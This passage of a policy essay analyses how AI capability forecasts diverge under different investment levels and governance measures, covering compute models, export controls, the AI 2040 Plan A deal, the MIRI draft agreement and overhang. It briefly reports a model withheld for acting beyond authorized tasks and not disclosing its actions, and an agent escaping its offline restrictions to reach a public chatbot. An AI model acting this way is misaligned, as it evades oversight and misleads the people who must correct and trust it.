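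AI research has similar limits. Parts of an experiment or training run have to wait for earlier parts to finish, and extra chips can't remove that wait. A million AI researchers also need to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Trammell uses the term parallelization technology for the tools that make this possible, such as Anthropic's teams of coordinated agents. If AI does all the research, there are three possible outcomes:

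- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual models hold.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology the research is about, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

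The three cases assume that returns to research are above 1, the usual condition for acceleration, but this is not enough to show that a small lead will grow. A limit on parallel work also affects compute policy differently from a compute bottleneck. If a company already had more AI researchers than it could coordinate, losing some of them would barely slow its research, so a cut in compute would slow progress less than the AI Futures Model estimates.

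Trammell leaves open whether the limit will delay rapid progress. AI agents can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so replacing human researchers with them could greatly increase the number who can work together. The agents may also get better individually, which would help even if their number stayed the same. Researchers have barely studied how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and measuring the group size at which additional agents stop helping.

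Some evidence suggests that running current agents repeatedly doesn't produce proportionally more progress. *Does AI speed up research?* estimates that, in March 2026, an agent could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of human work, but running it twice did not produce two weeks' worth. It compares the agent to a robot that can pick only the low apples on a tree. Agents have improved considerably since then, and METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research. But an agent can speed up research for a while by making the easier discoveries sooner, even if it doesn't help with the harder ones.

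Experiments with current agents might also be weak evidence about later ones. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* argues that returns to AI research labor will diminish as long as AI can't do the whole research process, even if progress would keep accelerating once a later system could do all of it. Epoch AI has described the data and assumptions in this debate as shakier than most people realize. How far the scenarios eventually diverge therefore depends heavily on parameters that nobody has measured well.

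### Investment in Epoch AI's GATE model

The AI Futures Model takes the growth of compute as given. *GATE* (2025) describes a three-part model, Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, in which investment responds to what AI can do.

The first part turns investment into effective compute by adding chips and improving hardware and software. Hardware and software each follow an equation like the one for software in the AI Futures Model, but with research spending as the input.

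The second part calculates automation from effective compute. Above a threshold, the share of economic tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective training compute. By default, AI can do every task once training compute reaches the equivalent of 10^36.5 operations. This figure is very uncertain, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10^33 to 10^41 possible.

The third part turns automation into economic output:

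output = (effective labor)^0.65 × (capital)^0.35

Effective labor includes human and AI workers. Tasks complement one another, so those that only humans can do limit total output. A single imaginary planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital and AI to maximize households' benefit from consumption over time. More automation raises output, which makes more money available for AI.

Epoch AI sets the returns to research at 1.25 for software and 5.2 for hardware, both above the threshold for acceleration. But it assumes that doubling research spending in a given year speeds up progress by only about 10% that year. If spending rose in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency would speed up software progress by about 2%. An early lead would still grow, because the returns are above the threshold, but far more slowly than in the head-start example, which also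 used returns of 1.25.

Users can represent policies and investment conditions by changing parameters to make investors less sure that AI will automate everything, reduce the share of research benefits that investors take into account, or raise the cost of expanding the chip supply quickly. With the default settings, adding chips equal to half the existing stock in one year costs 3.75 times as much per chip as expanding very gradually, and adding chips equal to the whole stock costs 10 times as much.

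In GATE, high costs discourage rapid expansion, but chips arrive as soon as the planner pays for them, without the lead time in the stock equation. Two scenarios with different spending therefore start to diverge immediately, so GATE is of little use for testing whether forecasts agree early on.

GATE's early investment figures are also unrealistic. According to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, the default version immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. The planner knows that automation will pay off, so it invests long before AI earns much. Epoch AI describes the model's results as conditional forecasts, most useful for understanding general patterns, not its own predictions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE puts artificial general intelligence in 2034 with median parameters.

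### How revenue pays for compute

Real investors lack the planner's foresight, so they look at revenue. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, a company 5 points behind the leader, or about four months behind at the current pace, would have a little less than half the leader's revenue.

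We can combine this with earlier estimates to see how strong the revenue loop might be. If a company had ten times as much research compute but the same algorithms, its time horizon would be 2.8 times as long. That is equivalent to about 7.5 index points and would roughly triple revenue. Once algorithms had also improved, the time horizon would be nearly 8 times as long and revenue about 10 times as high, enough to pay for roughly all of the extra compute.

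By these figures, the loop is close to the point at which a difference sustains itself. Suppose companies spend a constant share of revenue on compute, and something reduces that compute by 20%. Under the weaker, short-run relationship, revenue falls by 11%, which reduces compute further, and the total reduction in compute eventually reaches 36%. Under the long-run relationship, every round lowers compute by about another 20%, and the gap keeps growing.

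This calculation multiplies several rough estimates, and the link between capability and revenue may not be causal. Revenue also depends on how much compute a company uses to serve customers and how much profit it makes on each. The AI Futures Project expects revenue growth to slow soon, from tenfold a year at Anthropic to between five- and sevenfold. Each round of the loop takes time, because the company has to train a model, sell it, order chips and wait for them to arrive. The loop therefore contributes much more to later divergence than to differences in the first two years.

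### Why investors pay in stages

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, because the cost would be enormous and the returns are uncertain. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to pay for roughly a tenfold increase, see what it earns, and then decide about the next one. If the first step disappoints, they will have lost about 1% of the cost of the full thousandfold increase.

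An optional part of GATE represents this kind of learning. In Epoch AI's example, investors initially see a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than half of all tasks, a 30% chance that the limit is 80%, and a 20% chance that there is no limit. Once AI passes the halfway point, they rule out the lowest limit, and their probability of full automation rises to 45%. Until then, they invest less than they would if they were certain. Two scenarios with the same technology can therefore diverge just because investors in one are more cautious.

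If investors fund AI in stages, a disappointment has its greatest effect when they decide on the next stage. Better measures of AI's economic value could shorten the wait between stages. Epoch AI suggests that benchmarks might eventually predict returns well enough for investors to commit earlier.

### How a fall in confidence would spread

Confidence could fall after a disappointing model, a restriction on selling AI or a rise in interest rates. If lenders became more cautious, the companies that build data centers would probably postpone new projects first, so total compute would look normal for a year or two.

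Capabilities could respond sooner if an AI company that could no longer raise money easily moved compute from research to paying customers. If the share for research fell from 60% to 30%, research compute would halve within weeks, even with the same number of chips. The formula for the tenfold cut implies that progress would eventually be 1.7 times slower than with frozen compute. The company's next model would be weaker than investors had expected, which could make them even less willing to fund the next stage.

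Existing products would slow this decline. Customers can keep finding new uses for a model after its developer stops improving it, and a company that spends less on research needs less outside money. But many AI companies' lenders and shareholders are relying on the same rapid growth. Bad results at one company could therefore raise the cost of borrowing for its competitors, including those whose revenue is still growing.

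## How soon governance measures change capabilities

A government that wants to slow AI can order companies to change what they do, without waiting for investors to lose confidence. The time between proposing a policy and seeing its effect on AI systems has four parts:

- Adoption is the time that lawmakers or negotiators need to agree on a measure.
- Entry into force is the time between that decision and the date when the measure starts to apply.
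- Compliance is the time that companies need to change their behavior.
- Transmission is the time that a changed input, such as a smaller supply of chips, takes to affect released models. It includes the lead times of data centers.

Governance measures can take years to take effect or do so almost at once. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The act entered into force in August 2024, its obligations for general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. California's governor signed the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. When the White House shut down Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, users lost access almost at once. Two forecasters who assume strict regulation can therefore disagree by years about when it changes capabilities, just because one starts the scenario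 with a proposal and the other with a rule already in force.

### Effects that come before a law

Companies react to measures they expect, for example by stockpiling chips, and this can raise capabilities before the measures lower them. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Chinese internet companies had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, and the US tightened its export controls two months later.

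Developers who expect a cap on training runs have a reason to finish a large run first. They could shift compute to training from other uses, which in Whitfill and colleagues' model can almost double the time horizon in a short time. If the threat of a cap led companies to do this, capabilities would be higher at first with the cap than without it, and lower later.

Investors' expectations can also slow AI before a policy takes effect. One commenter discussing *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China deal, expected the stock market to crash as soon as governments announced the deal, because investors could not know whether the initial pause would end. Funding would then fall before inspections began.

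Companies may also slow down voluntarily. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Anthropic's leaders urged AI companies in September 2026 to slow model development, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the idea. If companies did so, a later law would make less difference, because development would already be slower without it.

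### From transparency laws to shutdown orders

The table orders common measures roughly from slowest to fastest. The times are estimates and start when the measure enters into force.

| Measure | What it changes directly | Time until capabilities change |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and audit laws | Disclosure and oversight | Little direct change |
| Export controls | One country's chip deliveries | One to several years |
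| Limits on the share of compute used for research | Experiments and training | Months |
| Caps on training compute | The size of new training runs | Months |
| Release standards | Which models users get | Immediate, but only for users |
| Shutdown orders | Models or machines in use | Hours to days |

The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not limit chips, training runs or research staff, so forecasts with and without them should stay close for many years. California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline, and the Illinois law adds yearly independent audits from 2028. The EU can restrict a model's access to its market, but this mostly affects what Europeans can use. *AI 2040* includes a fictional AI Transparency Act of 2027. Kokotajlo,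 who co-wrote it, told Lawfare that such reforms are good but do not seriously change the overall situation.

A release standard can delay a single model. As Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI dropped a model planned for October 2026 because it acted beyond its authorized tasks and did not always disclose what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so users waited about two to six weeks longer for a new flagship. At the current pace of progress, time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks, which is well within measurement error.

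OpenAI set the standard itself, but a legal standard could work the same way and might also change what a model can do. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to trade off making the model more persistent against keeping it from taking unauthorized actions. A developer that meets the standard by making its model less persistent gives up some useful capability.

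Even a ban on releasing new closed models would have a limited effect on users at first, because they could switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. Developers could keep using unreleased models for their own research, so progress inside the companies might hardly slow.

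But companies can stop training quickly. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline during training got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI ended the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had added precautions. A government order would take longer to adopt, but the physical steps would be the same.

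A moderate domestic rule could also take effect within months. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, list a requirement that companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. If a company now used 60% for research, the rule would cut its research compute to a third of the current level. By the AI Futures Project's formula for such cuts, progress would eventually be about 2.4 times slower than if compute and staff were frozen. The company would need no new data centers to comply, and it would earn more revenue from its existing ones.

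### US export controls on China

US export controls are the best real-world test of how restricting chips affects capabilities. In October 2022, the US began requiring licenses to sell chips to China if they exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of communication between chips. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, the leading AI chips at the time. It also restricted sales of chipmaking equipment.

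Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the computing power but had slower connections between chips. Chinese companies could buy them legally for about a year, until the US tightened the rules in October 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. Chinese companies also rented restricted chips in data centers abroad, and smugglers brought others into China.

The US later changed course several times. In 2025 it restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then reversed that decision. That December it announced it would allow sales of the stronger H200. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* attributes the loosening to Nvidia's lobbying. Because of these changes, there has been no long period of strict, stable controls to study.

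Controls that blocked half of a country's new chips would reduce its stock of compute as much as halving its orders would, but without the two-year lead time, so the stock would be about a third lower after one year. A stockpile would delay this, but if compute would otherwise grow 2.2-fold a year, the country would need to stockpile 1.4 times as much compute as it already runs to cover one year. Loopholes probably weakened the US controls more than stockpiles did.

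Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. More recent estimates are mostly in the lower part of this range. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a US-only pause. Kokotajlo also put the US lead at about six months in August 2026.

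The gap between US and Chinese models looks smaller on other measures. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which puts the two countries' top models 2.7% apart. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. But a small difference in scores can represent months of progress, and a developer may choose benchmarks that suit its model.

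At the current rate of progress, a seven-month lead means a time horizon almost four times as long, compared with twice as long at the historical rate. China could therefore stay seven months behind while the gap in time horizon grows.

It is unclear how much of the delay the controls caused. Epoch AI's comparison starts after the first controls, so it has no earlier baseline. US companies would probably have more compute even without the controls, because they invest more. The AI Futures Project assumes that the US has ten times as much AI compute as China before the proposed deal. A rough calculation using Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity, with horizons doubling every 4.3 months as they have since 2023, puts a developer with a tenth of the compute and the same algorithms about six months behind. The controls would account for about two of those months if they had halved China's compute,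 and four or five if they had cut it to a fifth.

The calculation assumes that Chinese developers can copy US algorithms. Without copying, a tenfold disadvantage would put them about 13 months behind in the same model. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress depends largely on US progress, which would explain why the actual delay is shorter. If that is right, the small delay is weak evidence of what would happen if the leading country restricted its own chips, because that country would have nobody to copy.

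Export controls can also encourage the restricted country to build its own supply, which weakens the controls over time, though the most complex equipment takes many years to develop. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement cites a Reuters report that Chinese engineers completed a prototype EUV lithography machine in 2025. It had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, about nine years after China began trying to build such a machine.

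### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a recommendation written as a year-by-year story. In the story, a deal between the US and China delays superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at everything, until 2040. Without the deal, companies would have built it in 2030. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim is to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

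In the story described in *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, the winner carries out a plan in 2029, and the infrastructure for the deal is ready in 2030. AI capabilities follow the same path with and without the deal for about three years because the story assumes that governments do nothing significant before then. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret this choice. He now thinks the US should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it, which would make the paths diverge sooner.

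In the sequence the blogger hardlyworking1 describes in *Executive summary*, countries first declare their computing infrastructure, then pause all new training runs and negotiate the rules for restarting. After that, they allow training only in data centers that foreign inspectors can monitor. Developers must publish their research but can keep their trained models private. According to *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the US and China also jointly control the supply of new chips and raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities step by step. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that matches top human experts and use it to work on making more powerful systems safe.

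The plan mainly restricts software and the use of compute. Forethought quotes the plan's projection that the stock of compute will grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, faster than installed capacity grows now, and by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034. Modeling the plan as a cut in chip production would therefore be wrong. Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity implies that if software stopped improving, fivefold annual growth in compute would roughly double time horizons each year, whereas they now grow tenfold a year.

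On the default path, top-expert AI and superintelligence both arrive around 2030, only two months apart. The deal would delay top-expert AI by about five years and superintelligence by about ten. The gap in capabilities between the two paths would open abruptly, because progress speeds up on the default path just as it slows under the deal.

These dates assume, among other things, that superintelligence is close. If it would otherwise arrive in 2038, delaying it to 2040 would gain only two years. If it is closer than assumed, the deal could come too late. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, before the deal begins.

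The plan also needs reliable monitoring. It estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology to take one to two years to prepare. A secret project might use the remaining chips. In a reply to critics, the plan's modelers estimated that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. Their formula for the effect of a compute cut implies that the project would need 14 years to do a year of those companies' work. But Kokotajlo's rough guess in the Lawfare interview was that a tenfold cut slows research only threefold. At that rate, a 30-fold cut would stretch a year of work to about five years, and the secret project could finish well before 2040.

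Regulators would also have to limit improvements in algorithms. A commenter on the announcement thinks that government agencies could not slow algorithmic progress by more than half. Even if they halved it, software efficiency would grow about threefold a year instead of tenfold. With compute growing fivefold, effective compute would grow about 16-fold a year, compared with about 23-fold today. That is only about 12% slower on a log scale, so the path to 2040 depends heavily on regulators enforcing the ceiling on capabilities.

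Finally, the 2040 date assumes that governments adopt Plan A and that it keeps working. The paper gives a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it, and around a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens before 2040. A forecast that assumed only that governments sign the deal would have to include its possible failure, and critics argue that the compute built up in the meantime would then allow a faster race.

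### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, drafted an agreement that would restrict both compute and algorithms. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, which is less than is needed to train today's leading models. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would remain unrestricted. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

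Better algorithms could produce more capable AI even with the permitted compute, so the agreement also bans research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. People could keep using existing AI systems.

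The agreement has no start date or forecast of capabilities, but its restrictions imply how capabilities would change. Frontier capabilities would diverge from the default path as soon as the ban took effect, then stay almost flat, potentially for decades, until developers could build superintelligence safely. Publicly available capabilities might keep rising for a few more months as companies released models they had already trained.

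*AI 2040* includes a similar option, Plan S, in which a ban on AI research slows progress at least tenfold. If a ban lengthened the doubling time of time horizons from 3.6 months to 36, time horizons on the default path would be twice as long as under the ban after four months, and eight times as long after a year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, doubts that a research taboo would be enough for a tenfold slowdown, and expects one to require intrusive AI-based surveillance. With weaker enforcement the gap would grow more slowly, but the cap on large training runs would still have an immediate effect.

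The agreement also assumes that almost every country takes part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the US and China stopped, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. A pause by one country can delay the world's frontier only until its competitors pass the point where it stopped. The delay might last longer than the present lead suggests if those competitors rely on copying the leader, as Kokotajlo argues about China.

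Verification is practical because frontier training now needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Scher and colleagues think that the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it today, but that new algorithms or more widespread hardware could weaken it. They acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. If governments wait, they could therefore end up with a less effective agreement and stop at a higher level of capability.

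### Whether governance implies late divergence

A cap on AI training, or an order to stop it, would produce a gap in capabilities within months. Export controls can take years to produce a large gap, and transparency laws may never produce one. The evidence therefore does not support a general rule that forecasts under different policies diverge late. Forecasts with a cap or a stop order would agree with forecasts without one for several years only if governments adopt the measure late, companies need a long time to comply, or enforcement is weak.

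Uncertainty about when a policy starts can make a fast-acting policy look slow. Suppose time horizons grow tenfold a year until a policy stops all progress, and the policy is equally likely to start today or in one, two, three or four years. The table shows the average gap between time horizons with and without the policy, calculated in doublings and converted back into a ratio.

| Time from today | Gap if the policy starts today | Average gap if the start is uncertain |
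|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 years | 100 times | 4 times |
| 5 years | 100,000 times | 1,000 times |

After one year, the average gap is smaller than the usual measurement error, even though the policy works instantly. If forecasters each assumed a different starting date, they would seem as a group to expect a gradual effect, when in fact they were uncertain about politics. Asking them about a policy that takes effect on a fixed date would remove this problem.

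## Why scenario gaps can close again

The gap between two scenarios can close after a restriction collapses, because AI may then progress unusually fast. It can also close while the restriction is still in force, if extra compute stops making a noticeable difference or if restricted developers copy unrestricted ones.

### Catching up after a pause

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models of what happens when a leading lab pauses larger training runs and then resumes them. In one, the lab returns to the path it would have been on without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate, so a one-year pause leaves the lab permanently a year behind that path. AI Impacts expects the truth to be in between.

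Whitfill and colleagues' equations can give either result, depending on whether companies keep adding chips during the pause. Suppose all developers stop research and training for a year. Assume that compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year and, for simplicity, that λ and β are both 1. The table shows how many times longer the time horizon would have been without the pause.

| | Chips keep accumulating | Chip purchases stop too |
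|---|---|---|
| End of the pause | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| After the first new training run | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 1 year after the pause | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 2 years after the pause | 1.02 | 3.5 |

If chips keep accumulating during a one-year pause, developers can train with as much compute when it ends as they would have had without it. Their algorithms are a year behind, but the next year's experiments use four times as much compute as those missed during the pause would have, which makes up for most of the loss. If companies also stop buying chips during the pause, everything happens a year later.

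Catching up is harder when AI does much of the research. As in the earlier head-start example, the gap in software does not shrink if returns to research are 1 or more.

Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for a historical precedent for overhang and found none. A reader of the AI Impacts blog objected that AI may be different because it may depend more on compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. Most technologies advance through research into the technology itself, so little builds up while that research stops. This is the difference between the two columns of the table, so the lack of precedents is only weak evidence against an overhang in AI. It is stronger evidence that a pause which also stops chip production would cause a lasting delay.

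### Davidson's argument about Plan A

In July 2026, Tom Davidson argued in an essay for Forethought that Plan A would create a dangerous overhang by holding back software from about 2030 while compute keeps growing. If the deal broke down, developers could use all that compute for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems.

The plan projects that compute will at first grow fivefold a year, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude. Three years at that rate add 2.1 orders of magnitude, or roughly 100-fold growth, by the start of 2033. One more year at that rate and six years at about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year add another 1.9, or roughly 100-fold again, by 2040. Davidson then uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Two tenfold increases make it 5² = 25 times faster,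 and four make it 5⁴ = 625 times faster, which he rounds to 600.

Any error in the fivefold estimate compounds. The table shows how long a year's worth of progress would take with other values, including 3, Kokotajlo's rough guess, and 8, the upper end of the AI Futures Project's interval.

| Speed-up per tenfold increase in compute | If the deal fails in 2033 | If the deal fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
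| 3 | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The 2040 figures are probably too extreme. They are based on the assumption that every tenfold increase helps as much as the one before, which is unlikely given the limits on parallel work that Trammell describes. The 2033 figures are more plausible because they require much less extrapolation.

Even an extreme speed-up would not undo most of the delay. Suppose AI was one year away from superintelligence when the deal began, and the deal fails after three years. At the old pace, superintelligence would arrive three years later than it would have without the deal. With a 25-fold speed-up, the remaining year of work takes two weeks, so superintelligence arrives about two years late. If the deal lasts ten years, the delay is still about nine. An overhang can save at most the time the remaining work would have taken.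 An overhang could close the gap in capabilities within days or weeks of the deal's failure, but only if capabilities on the unrestricted path had stopped rising by then.

Davidson mainly worries that the speed would leave little time to notice and fix problems. He thinks the overhang matters less if catastrophe is almost certain without a deal, and more if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, because the deal could then create the conditions for one.

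Under the plan, companies publish new algorithms and regulators ban the ones they judge too dangerous to use, so unused algorithms also build up. A country that broke the deal could start using them all at once. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would gain enough compute and knowledge to do this.

### The authors' reply

In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, Kokotajlo accepts that an overhang would build up under the plan. He says developers might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute if the deal broke down, so everything would happen faster. To counter this, the plan calls for destroying the data centers built after the deal, which would return the world roughly to its earlier position. The US would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China would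 put its own data centers in Canada on similar terms.

If this worked, an intelligence explosion would be no faster than it would have been before the deal, except for any gain from the banned algorithms. The delay would then be close to the full length of the deal.

Forethought's essay gives three reasons to doubt that it would work:

- Detection might take days, by which time the intelligence explosion could be over or the violator could have copied its models and algorithms elsewhere.
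- The violator might defend its data centers or secretly disable the shutdown mechanism.
- The other country might decide not to retaliate, because it would lose its own data centers too.

Davidson considers the last problem the most serious. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation if it attacks, but here the same fear would discourage a country from enforcing the deal. Retaliation would also have to include chip factories and robots, which by then could be most of the physical economy. China would have another reason to hesitate. In the plan, it has more than half as much compute as the US by 2040, but the older chips both countries keep in storage would leave it with only a tenth as much.

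These objections matter early, because if compute grows fivefold a year, the data centers subject to destruction would hold four fifths of the world's compute after one year. A forecaster who thinks the deal might fail should therefore give substantial weight to scenarios in which the compute survives.

Davidson tentatively prefers stopping hardware growth first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could later allow more chips if this approach proved unsafe, whereas persuading them to destroy existing chips would be much harder. If the restriction collapsed, developers could run the improved algorithms on more hardware, but they would need years to build large data centers and chip factories, so the gap would close more slowly.

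*Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the AI Futures Project, says a version of this idea is worth developing and would be easier to enforce. In the comments, a co-author of the plan defended the original approach, arguing that algorithms spread to secret projects but compute does not. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could by themselves delay AI progress by 15 to 30 years in many cases. That is a guess, but it shows how much the expected delay depends on which input governments restrict.

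### Measures with and without a ceiling

Two scenarios can also converge with no change in policy, depending on how forecasters measure capability. In 2025, Gundlach and other researchers at MIT argued that "meek models", which developers train on a small fixed budget, would eventually catch up with the frontier. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that they catch up on some measures but not others.

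The original argument compares a developer that spends exponentially more on training each year with one whose spending stays flat. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, so effective compute grows for both, but it grows faster for the big spender. Training loss falls as a power of effective compute, which gives

gap in loss = A × (small developer's compute)^−α − A × (big spender's compute)^−α

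where A and α are constants. Both terms shrink toward zero, so the gap must eventually close. It takes a long time, though. Suppose effective compute grows fourfold a year for the small developer and 16-fold for the big spender, and α is about 0.15, which means that halving the loss takes roughly 90 times as much compute. The gap peaks after about three years at a quarter of the initial loss. It is still about a tenth of the initial loss after ten years and about 1% after twenty.

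Fogelson and colleagues generalize this to any measure P that does not fall as compute C rises. They call the measure meek if

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows

for every pair of growth rates b > a > 1 and every starting level of compute C₀. Otherwise they call it mighty. A measure with a maximum, such as a percentage score, is always meek because both developers approach the same ceiling. A measure without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), provided that its growth is reasonably regular. This is a very demanding condition. Even a measure that rises with the logarithm of compute, which most people would describe as having steeply diminishing returns, gives the big spender an ever larger lead.

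The same mathematics applies to two scenarios with different investment, as long as effective compute keeps growing in both. A complete ban on training and research would stop that growth (*a* = 1), so a developer far below the ceiling would stay there until the ban ended.

Whether the gap between two scenarios grows or closes can depend on the measure. In the earlier worked example, the slow scenario's growth rate halves after year 2. If the 80% time horizon is always a quarter of the 50% time horizon, then on the type of curve METR uses, an AI with a 50% time horizon of H hours succeeds on tasks of L hours with probability H / (H + L). The table applies this formula to tasks that take a person 40 hours.

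| Year | Ratio of time horizons | Success rate, fast scenario | Success rate, slow scenario | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 21% | 21% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 47% | 33% | 14 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 90% | 62% | 29 |
| 8 | 35 | 99.7% | 90% | 9 |
| 10 | 116 | 99.97% | 97% | 3 |

The time horizons keep moving apart, but the success rates diverge until about year 5 and then converge. Fogelson and colleagues find the same pattern when they project METR's trend forward from GPT-4 for tasks of 4 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours. The gap closes sooner for shorter tasks.

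Success rates and time horizons can behave so differently because a small reduction in the error rate lets an AI complete much longer tasks. If a task consists of independent steps and the AI fails at each with probability 1%, it has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises this to 693 steps, although the success rate on a single step rises only from 99% to 99.9%. In year 10 of the table, the slow scenario's AI fails at about 3% of week-long tasks, roughly 110 times as often as the fast scenario's. This difference could be decisive for a company that lets AI work unsupervised, while a company that checks every result might hardly notice it.

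Chess engines with more compute keep getting stronger relative to other engines, but any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so extra compute no longer matters to someone who only wants to beat humans.

Some dangerous capabilities may matter mainly once they pass a threshold, as with beating a human at chess. If most of the harm becomes possible once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a weapon, restricting compute only delays the harm as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving. Other risks have no obvious ceiling, such as how many targets an attacker can hit at once. In direct competition, even a tiny advantage might win every time, so the leader could still win a contract or a conflict while its lead on a benchmark shrinks.

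The gap in compute may not keep growing either. Fogelson and colleagues point out that investment can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to pay for it. If customers mostly use AI for tasks that cheaper models already do well, the biggest spenders will have less reason to keep increasing their spending, and the investment scenarios will move closer together.

### How copying limits a gap

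A restricted developer can also catch up by using methods and models from unrestricted ones. Suppose its time horizon would double every 14 months without outside help, while an unrestricted leader's doubles every 7 months. After three years, the leader's time horizon would be 5.9 times as long as the restricted developer's. If the restricted developer can match anything the leader does within a year, the ratio rises to 3.3 after two years and then stays there, with the restricted developer one year behind.

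Copying can help restricted developers catch up only if there is an unrestricted leader to copy from. If a restriction applies worldwide, copying can't close the gap between that scenario and one without the restriction. A forecast of Chinese capabilities under US export controls should therefore allow for copying, but a forecast of the world's best AI under a global agreement should not.

Copying also depends on how easily methods spread. Fogelson and colleagues assume that all developers share improvements in hardware and algorithms, but leading companies increasingly have private data, secret methods and software designed for their own chips. Secrecy delays convergence on measures with a ceiling, but prevents it only if shared progress stops completely. Published methods may also be of limited use to a small developer. Gundlach and colleagues found that many gains from better algorithms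 appear only at large scale.

Kokotajlo expects Plan A's publication requirement and slower progress to let other companies and countries reach the frontier. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, rejects this in a critique quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. He compares relying on a capability ceiling to spread AI with relying on rent control to supply housing, and he thinks incentives to develop and adopt AI products would work better. His objection is stronger for the spread of useful products than for whether competitors can reach the frontier. Once the leaders have to stop at a ceiling, their competitors only need to reach a fixed target, and the plan also gives many of them much more compute.

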